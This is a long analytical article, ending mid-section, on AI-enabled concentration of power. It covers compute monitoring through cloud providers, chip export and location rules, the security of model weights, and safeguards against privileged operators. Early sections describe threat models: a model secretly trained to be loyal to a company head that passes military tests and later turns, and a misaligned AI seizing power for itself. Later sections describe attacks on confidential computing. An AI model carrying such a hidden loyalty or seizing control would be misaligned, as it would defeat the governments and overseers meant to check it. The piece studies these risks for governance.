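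Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it said the lawmakers had been able to vote partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

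Davidson and his colleagues argue that AI could replace much of this cooperation. Surveillance shows how much labour it might save. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch a country of about 16 million. Suppose a security service today collects 5,000 tokens of messages per day from each of 10 million people. At the speed in the table's top row, about a dozen chips could read all the messages and write a 1,000-token report on every 8,000 tokens. The service would still need a way to obtain the messages and police to act on the reports.

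The paper describes several ways someone could use labour-saving AI to take power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, so that it passes the army's tests and later turns against the government. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion to become strong enough to take over.

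### Physical force and military networks

Controlling a data centre does not give someone the physical force to arrest a president or occupy a parliament. In Seoul, Yoon could have used AI to track lawmakers' phones and plan troop movements, but he would still have needed soldiers to block the doors. This is a strong objection to the idea that someone could seize a country today with a large cluster of chips. The objection will weaken if armed forces replace soldiers with drones and robots that need few human operators.

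Military networks are also separate from commercial ones, so an executive who controls every machine in Abilene cannot use them to give orders on a classified network. But the separation does not protect against a model with a secret loyalty, because the loyalty would be trained into the weights that the army installs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments test models for secret loyalties and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

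Neither measure would do much to stop a president or defence minister who openly ordered the armed forces to adopt AI that obeyed only that leader. Separate networks protect a state much better from outsiders, including technology companies, than from its own leaders.

### Rival companies and downloadable models

A would-be ruler would also face other people with capable AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind could have had more. Meta's AI lab had the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, and SpaceXAI had about 615,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that much of the world's capacity serves other users. If the head of one company used its models to attack the government, the government could use another company's models to defend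 itself.

Competition between AI companies limits what one company's leader could do, but the companies are not fully independent. Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a cloud provider might be able to switch off a rival just when the public most needed an alternative. All five leading developers that Epoch compares belong to American companies, so the US government could put pressure on all of them at once. It put pressure on one of them, Anthropic, in June 2026.

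Downloadable models are harder to switch off than closed ones, because anyone with suitable chips can run them. The best are some months behind the best closed models. They give many people access to the same knowledge, but how much work a group can get from them depends on how many chips it has. With 100 chips, an opposition group could run about 420 agents on long documents, while a group that controlled the Abilene data centre could run about 1.7 million.

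A lead of a few months could also grow. Epoch notes that if a company put millions of AI workers onto AI research, they might speed up progress and so make the AI workers more numerous and more capable. One of the main uncertainties in the argument is whether this would leave rivals far behind. If it did not, the group would have to act before its competitors caught up.

### Whether anyone would notice

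Using a whole campus for a secret project would be hard to hide. Customers would lose service, and the cloud provider's engineers would see the change in the control plane. Epoch estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold, so large numbers of chips are unlikely to be idle.

A small share of a data centre's capacity would be easier to take. Five per cent of Abilene's would be about 20,000 GB200s, enough to run about 84,000 agents working on long documents. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute in 2025 to run models for users and for itself, and the rest for training and experiments, so an extra internal project might not seem unusual. The company that owns the chips might see that they were in use without knowing what for.

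Employees of the AI company are another obstacle to a secret project. Staff have to approve it, give it access and keep it out of the usual logs, and any of them could refuse or tell the press. Microsoft's employees, for example, protested about its work for the Israeli military. If AI agents took over the work of engineers and security staff, there would be fewer potential witnesses, and a leader with enough privileged access could instruct the agents not to report the project.

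That leader would then have to trust the agents. A reader commenting on the post of *AI-enabled coups* on the LessWrong forum argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, to seize power for itself. Few people would be left who could stop it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes an overconfident plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

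The argument is most convincing for a government that already commands an army and can use AI to replace reluctant officials. It is less convincing for a company's leaders, who would need to overcome rivals, cloud providers, their own staff and the state. In both cases, the argument depends on future systems that can do much more without human help. Mass surveillance needs far less, since a government could read millions of people's messages with a downloadable model and one rack of chips. Spreading AI among more companies would therefore not prevent it.

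### What experts think of the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, including AI-driven concentration of power and resources. The survey used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and reasons, and could then change their own answers.

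On average, they estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) that this risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 11%. When all the experts were asked to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included concentrated power. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

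These figures cover more than the risk of a coup. The survey's description of the risk also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert who expected a few companies to cause huge financial losses could therefore have given the same answer as one who feared a dictatorship.

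The experts may also have been more worried than most, because some volunteered for the survey and each rated only risks in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously, but its percentages should be given much less weight.

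The experts rated companies that supply compute, cloud services or data as the least vulnerable to AI risks in general. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to AI developers and governments.

### Stealing the weights

People in charge of an AI company can misuse its models without stealing anything. They already have the weights, the chips and the right to give orders, so the main protections against them are rules, witnesses and outside oversight. A thief has to get the weights out and find other machines to run them on, but can then remove the safeguards and ignore the company's rules.

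A model's weights can fit on a portable drive. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes in the compressed form that Epoch considered, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over an hour. A company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than four and a half days, which gives the company more time to notice.

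How much a thief can do with a stolen AI model depends on how many chips they have to run it. One rack of 72 GB200 chips could run about 300 agents working on long documents, which is enough to be useful to a criminal gang. A state with its own large data centres could run many more.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels (SLs). Each describes a system that would probably stop a certain kind of attacker:

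| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
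| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping copies of the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and checking for insider threats. It considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

The companies' own statements give only a rough idea of how well they protect their model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections meant to stop organised criminals, corporate spies and most employees. They were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. They therefore fell somewhat short of SL3, which includes protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended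 about SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

Both companies were describing goals, and their protections may have improved since. Outsiders can't easily check these protections, partly because detailed descriptions would also help attackers. But neither company promised in its 2025 standard to protect against a determined operation by a major state.

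Better protection against theft can make misuse by a company's leaders harder to detect. If only five people can access a model's weights, a spy has fewer people to bribe, but a chief executive who wants to misuse the model also has fewer people to persuade. The company can reduce this problem by letting independent auditors see how staff use the model, without giving the auditors access to the weights.

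Spies can also benefit from stealing other secrets. In March 2024, the Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer for copying confidential files to his personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

### The microphone at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in one of its conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company used its own AI models to examine the device and work out who had planted it. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and the company fired him.

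According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. The room had no camera inside until OpenAI installed one, which then recorded him going in and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and he left a bag containing a second recording device elsewhere in the building.

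Prosecutors told the court that the engineer appeared to have considerable support from a foreign government. They said a Saudi military official had paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the United States the day after his arrest, according to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*. His lawyers said he had bought his family's tickets to Saudi Arabia himself, for his paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. They also said the official was a relative by marriage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

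OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone can't copy weights, but executives' conversations could reveal how the company trains its models or who has access to them. Prosecutors have not said what he planned to do with any recordings. If the allegations are true, he was the kind of insider that SL3 should stop, and OpenAI caught him only after he had planted the device.

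### The intrusion at Anthropic

Also in October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed accepted research standards.

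If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models worked. Internal messages could still help an attacker identify the engineers with access to the weights and write convincing emails to them.

The intrusion also suggests that RAND's levels may become harder to maintain. RAND measures attackers partly by how many experts they have and how long they can work, and AI agents can add to both. A small group with rented chips may soon be able to attempt operations that used to need a criminal syndicate.

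## Using cloud providers to check AI customers

A small group that wants to run AI agents on rented chips needs a company willing to rent to it. That company can find out who the group is and how much computing it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments oversee advanced AI through these companies, by legally requiring the owners of large AI data centres to check their biggest customers.

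Banks already do similar work for governments. They verify who their customers are, keep records of transfers, report suspicious ones and sometimes freeze accounts. Few AI data centre operators can support the most advanced models, so their regulator would supervise far fewer companies than a banking regulator does.

### Four jobs for a provider

Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 chips to train a large AI model. Under the proposal, the provider would have four roles:

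- As a securer, it protects the buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals the model weights or shuts the system down.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about who rented the chips and how much they used.
- As a verifier, it checks the start-up's identity and tests what the start-up has told regulators against those records.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off the start-up's access if the start-up breaks the rules, for example by training a model without a licence that the law requires.

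Providers already do much of the security and record-keeping, because customers expect security and providers need usage records for billing. Verifying would be a newer job. Enforcing would use the power to suspend customers, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, but on behalf of a regulator and under public rules.

Heim and colleagues expect cloud providers to hold most customer records themselves and release them to the government in response to a warrant or after finding a violation. A regulator might still require an automatic report when a customer starts a very large training run.

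The scheme is proposed as a concept that needs more legal and technical work. It also depends on several countries adopting it, since a customer could avoid the checks in one country by renting chips in another.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without reading a customer's files:

| Record | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who opened the account and who pays | Who is behind a shell company or reseller |
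| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | How much the customer actually did |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard the chips worked | What they worked on |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips work together or answer many outside users | The content, if the customer encrypts it |

Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, which exchange data with each other but send little outside. A public chatbot receives a stream of short requests, usually fewer at night. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use, and estimate how much computing each job consumed, using data they mostly already have.

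The difference between training a model and running it has become less clear with newer training methods, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones. Much of that training consists of running the model. A customer could also add pointless work to disguise the pattern, and the proposal lists evasion among its unsolved problems.

Providers can't tell from these records whether a model is dangerous. A company training a model on protein structures to find medicines could rent the same chips for the same length of time, and use as much power, as a company training a model to break into computers. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't currently check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a promised safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let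 customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

### Adding up a training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

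Suppose each of the start-up's 10,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of an H100. Training rarely reaches top speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, so assume the start-up gets 40% of it. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

That is just above the threshold. The provider knows the number of chips, their top speed and the rental period from its own records, but it may have to estimate the 40%. If the true figure were 38%, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. The provider can therefore tell when a customer is close to the threshold, but may not be able to tell whether the customer has crossed it.

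Large developers easily pass 10²⁵ operations. If a training run could use the whole Abilene campus at the same 40% utilisation, it would reach that total in about seven hours.

The EU threshold counts all the computing used to train a model, wherever it happens. If the start-up did half of the training on Amazon's chips and half on Google's, each provider would record about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and neither would see that the start-up had passed the limit. Splitting one run between distant sites slows it down, but a developer can easily do the first stage of training with one provider and a later stage with another, and it may also own some chips. Anthropic, for example, uses machines owned by Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, so none of the three could work out Anthropic's total from its own records.

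A regulator could add the records together if every provider had identified the customer correctly. Otherwise, a developer that used two subsidiaries with different names could look like two smaller developers.

A threshold on training operations is a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, but it gives little information about how dangerous a particular use of the finished model is. Someone could download Kimi K2.6 and use it to read a whole city's messages without doing any training. Their provider would see chips running a model, but a popular translation service could produce the same record. A developer could also train a model above the threshold and use it only for weather forecasts.

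### Know-your-customer rules

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who helped write the 2024 proposal, suggested know-your-customer rules for AI computing in 2023. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write similar rules for foreign customers.

The US Department of Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have contained the customer's name, postal and email addresses, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses.

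The draft covered models that had at least tens of billions of weights and could help with activities such as online deception or flooding a website with traffic. A provider might be able to infer the number of weights from the size of the job, but it could not have told from a bill or an electricity meter whether the model could help with such activities. The draft left the Commerce Secretary to decide how to judge that.

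The draft had not taken effect when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. Part of the draft's legal basis remained, because it also rested on an order from Trump's first term.

Export controls reintroduced customer checks in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Data centres and chip exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A licence may also be required if a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such a company.

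The rule narrows but does not abandon the bureau's older position that renting out computing is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It controls the movement of the chips and makes remote use a condition, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule counts computing as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The American rule can therefore affect much smaller customers than the European one, but only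 if they are headquartered in the places it targets.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s from each of several unrelated operators would appear to stay below the limit at each, which is the same gap as in the split training run.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. To apply the exemption, a data centre's operator has to know what the customer's programs do. If the customer encrypts its work, the operator may have little evidence of this except the customer's word.

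Operators that already serve such companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and Commerce is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. The rule is narrower than what Heim and colleagues wanted, which also included records on the largest American customers.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the US Commerce Department clearer authority over rented computing. The bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The department could then regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, even though the chips stayed in the United States.

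The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a similar bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. The House bill has not become law.

The Chip Security Act deals with AI chip smuggling. Its sponsors want exported chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they are still where the buyer said they would be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

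Commerce could check a chip's location in several ways, including inspections, statements by the company that controls the chips, and signals sent over the internet. To use signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

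A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant. The test also can't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Singapore would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the requirements were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. Its existing Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers monitor their chips across sites, makes the claim more plausible.

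*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the March text of the bill. The bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to get the missing chips back. It also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the bill's wording.

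The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December, the House's annual defence bill included the act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to vote on the text as of 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither the AIAIAI.FYI report nor the Techkoll report lists the Remote Access Security Act among the bills included.

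A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced in the House in June and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### Surveillance and exclusion

Records collected to find dangerous AI projects could also be used for other purposes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing, and they could learn from a rival's usage records when its next model is due and how large it will be. A government could use the same records to identify companies training models it dislikes. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that officials may act against an AI company without publishing their evidence.

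A customer could also lose its service because of a mistaken suspicion. Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy's email for about a week based on its own reading of sanctions rules. An operator that faces penalties for serving the wrong company may refuse anyone with a complicated Chinese shareholding, because turning away one customer is cheaper than a long investigation. November's rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there that meet certain reporting conditions. A Malaysian start-up may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

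Lu examines two amendments to the US Constitution that might limit how far such monitoring could go. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to a company searching its own systems for its own reasons, but a provider that inspects customers' data only because the government requires it may count as the government's agent.

US courts give weaker protection to information that people voluntarily hand to a business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu expects this weaker protection to apply to much of what a provider needs for billing, including the number of chips and the length of a training run. Encrypted files are different because a customer has not really shared contents that the provider cannot read. A broadly worded clause in the terms of service might not count as consent to a search.

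The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have treated computer code as speech. Lu thinks a law that made providers write software to decrypt customers' data would probably be unconstitutional because it would compel speech. Requiring providers to report routine usage figures would probably be acceptable, but requiring them to give an opinion on whether a customer's model is dangerous would be more doubtful, which is a problem for a rule like the 2024 draft.

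These are predictions about how judges would apply older cases to a new kind of monitoring. Even if they are right, the people whom the American rules mainly target would benefit least, because foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment. A Chinese or Malaysian customer might have to hope that the provider objected on its own behalf.

Supporters of monitoring reply that it can work with very little data. Heim and colleagues would monitor only customers with enough computing power for the most advanced models, mostly large companies, and collect only what regulators need. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that checking a chip's location does not enable government surveillance. This is true of the customer's files, but the government would still learn where the customer's machines are.

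Limits on data do more to protect privacy than to prevent exclusion. A provider that sees only chips, hours and power has no good evidence that a customer is doing anything dangerous, but it has enough to ask questions or to tell a regulator that the customer may have crossed a threshold. If officials want to read the customer's files, they can use that data to ask a judge for a warrant. This keeps the provider out of the files, but a careful criminal who stays below the threshold may never attract attention.

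Somebody outside both the provider and the ministry should review any decision to cut off a customer, preferably before the service stops, because a court order for data would not help a customer cut off by mistake. In an emergency, such as an AI system spreading itself across the internet, the review could take place within days of the cut-off. Lu favours narrow rules that protect privacy. For a company whose whole business runs on rented chips, rules on who can cut it off and who can reverse that decision matter at least as much.

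### When the provider is also the AI developer

These checks require the provider and the customer to be different companies. When Google trains a Gemini model on its own chips, no outside provider checks its identity or compares its claims with a bill. Meta and SpaceXAI can also train models on machines they own.

Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". But if the rules apply, Google's data centre staff must report on Google's AI researchers, and both answer to the same chief executive, who could order the staff to leave a project out of the records. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would be about 0.2% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025, so someone visiting the sites or reading the electricity bills would be unlikely to notice the omission.

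A cloud provider may not be strict with an AI customer that is also a close business partner. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earns money from renting it chips, so it has strong reasons not to cut Anthropic off over a suspected breach.

The EU requires the developer to report a large training run, whoever owns the chips, so the duty applies to Google as well as to a start-up that rents them. The Commission could check the start-up's figures against its cloud provider's records, but Google would supply both sets of figures for its own run. Outside auditors with direct access to the machines' logs could provide an independent check. The Chip Security Act has a similar weakness. U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed, as one acceptable method, a periodic statement by an American company that its own chips were all accounted for.

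## Technical limits on the operator's access

An outside auditor who checks Google's records needs to know that Google's own administrators haven't changed them. Providers and customers use safeguards to limit what people with privileged access can do, but most of these safeguards work better against a single dishonest engineer than against the engineer's employer.

### Fewer rights, for less time

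The simplest safeguard is to give people only the rights their jobs require. The organisation lists the tasks in each job, gives each account the rights needed for those tasks, and removes rights that are no longer used. A database engineer might be allowed to restart a database and see how full it is, but not to open its tables. Done well, this limits all four powers.

Access limits fail when someone grants too many rights, as the US Treasury's payments bureau did when it mistakenly gave a DOGE employee editing rights. Employees also accumulate rights as they change jobs, because few complain about having too many.

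A stricter version gives engineers no permanent rights to live systems. To fix a fault, an engineer requests access, giving the system, the reason and the time needed. A manager or a program approves the request, and the control plane grants rights that expire after an hour or so. If an engineer needs access for two hours a week, someone who stole the engineer's password could use those rights directly for only about 1% of the week.

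However, the thief can also file a request, and a reason like "investigating slow server" looks the same whoever writes it. Even an hour of access can be enough to do serious damage, as Muneeb Akhter allegedly deleted about 96 databases in less time than that. Most organisations also keep emergency accounts that skip the approval step in case the approval system breaks down.

Microsoft offers some customers a service called Customer Lockbox, under which its engineers need the customer's approval before opening the customer's data during a support case. The service doesn't apply in certain emergencies, or when a legal order requires Microsoft to hand over the data.

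### Approval by several people

An organisation can require several people to approve a dangerous order, such as deleting all backups or releasing a master key. One person submits the order, the others check it and sign it with their own keys, and the system carries it out once enough people have signed. This can limit all four powers when people use them through commands, but it can't stop physical acts such as cutting a cable.

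Suppose an order needs three of five people, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of them, through a bribe or a hacked laptop. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets at least three signatures with this probability:

- exactly three people: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

(There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five, and 5 ways to choose four.) The total is about 0.00116, so the rule fails about 0.12% of the time. Relying on one person would be about 43 times as likely to fail.

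Now suppose all five answer to one superior, who can order them to sign and who also has a 5% chance of being corrupt or compromised. The probability of failure becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.051

That is 5.1%, slightly worse than relying on one person. Requiring all five signatures would only lower it to 5.0%, because one superior can order all five to sign, just as one faulty update can stop both a site and its backup. Even if each of the five had an even chance of refusing, half of the superior's corrupt orders would still get three signatures. The rule is much stronger if some of the approvers work for the customer or an outside auditor, because the superior can't dismiss them.

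Requiring several approvers can also fail if they all rely on the same source of information. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a transfer. The hackers had altered the web page that the approvers used to check the transfer, so the theft looked like a routine transfer to all of them.

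An administrator may be able to change the software that counts the signatures. To guard against this, an organisation can split the key itself, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each of the five people receives one point on a parabola, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can find the key. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two people learn nothing about it. The key is still vulnerable when three people combine their points, because the machine they use then holds the whole key.

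Strict rules also hinder honest work. If a repair needs approval from three of five people, and each is unreachable 20% of the time, too few will be available for an urgent repair almost 6% of the time.

### Logs that administrators can't alter

A protected log records each action and immediately sends the entry to a separate system, where the administrator who took the action has no rights. Each entry also includes a fingerprint, a short number computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

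*f*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *f*ₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones, so a customer who has kept a recent fingerprint can detect the change even if the provider runs both systems.

Logs help people discover misuse of any of the four powers afterwards, and the prospect of discovery may deter some of it, but logs don't directly prevent it. They fail if the system never writes the entry or if the entry names the wrong person, as when Treasury staff opened payment systems for a DOGE employee who had no account. They also fail if nobody reads them. The State Department caught the 2023 email theft because its staff read the logs.

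### Customer-held keys

Providers normally encrypt stored data with keys that they also look after. A customer-held key changes the process:

1. The provider's storage service creates a data key and encrypts a file with it.
2. The customer's key server encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves it. The provider keeps only this encrypted copy.
3. When a program needs the file, the provider sends the encrypted data key to the customer's server.
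4. The customer's server logs the request, checks it against the customer's rules, and either returns the usable data key or refuses.

Google sells such a service, Cloud External Key Manager. Writing for Google Cloud in *Choice, compliance, and collaboration*, Abeltino (2026) says the service creates a technical barrier to outsiders reading data without the customer's consent and knowledge. This description is fair for stored files.

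The barrier is lower while a program is working, because after the fourth step the provider's machine has both the data key and the readable file. A key server that automatically approves thousands of requests an hour is also unlikely to detect one made for a spy. Customers can avoid both problems by encrypting data before they upload it, but then the provider's ordinary programs can't search it or calculate with it.

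Customer-held encryption keys limit the provider's ability to read data. Good encryption also lets the customer detect changes to a file, but the provider can still delete the file. Holding the keys creates new risks for the customer, whose programs stop if its key server breaks down and whose data is lost if it loses the master key.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the hypervisor and the provider's engineers see scrambled data. A customer who sends a key to such a machine needs to know that the machine really works this way and is running the right program. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the hardware can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.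 This is called remote attestation:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key, *k*, and certifies the matching public key.
2. The customer sends the processor a random number, *n*.
3. The processor computes the fingerprint of the program it has loaded, H(program), and signs it together with the random number: *s* = Sign(*k*, H(program), *n*).
4. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old answer.
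5. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that unlocks its data.

Attestation limits the provider's ability to alter the program as well as to read data, because an altered program would have a different fingerprint. It doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, because attestation depends on the chip maker's certificate.

### The attacks of 2025

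In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham announced an attack called Battering RAM. They built a small circuit board for less than €50, placed it between the processor and the memory, and extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers. Another team published a similar attack, WireTap.

Both attacks worked only on an older type of memory. In October, the WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended their work to the newer type with an attack called TEE.fail. Schneier reports that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system. The researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the protected systems of Intel and AMD.

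Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. Intel restated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD gave it as the reason for planning no fix for Battering RAM, in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was assessing it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD has made an exception for another flaw that requires physical access, releasing protections in December 2025, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

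Leaving out physical attacks creates a large gap in the cloud, though it is reasonable for a laptop in a locked office. The cloud operator has physical access to the servers, and customers buy confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust the operator. KU Leuven's researchers suggest that maintenance staff or a government could carry out their attack without leaving a trace.

However, someone has to open a server and fit a device in it. An engineer working from home can't do that, and doing it to thousands of servers would be hard to keep secret. Forged attestations are more worrying, because an operator could use them to persuade customers to send data to an unprotected machine. A later attack required no added hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes how a malicious cloud host could use it to read protected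 memory and forge attestations on AMD systems.

Confidential computing protects well against most of a provider's staff, but much less well against a provider or government that is determined to read one customer's data. It would also be an unreliable way for AI developers to prove to regulators how they trained a model, since some developers own the machines.

### A copy with another provider

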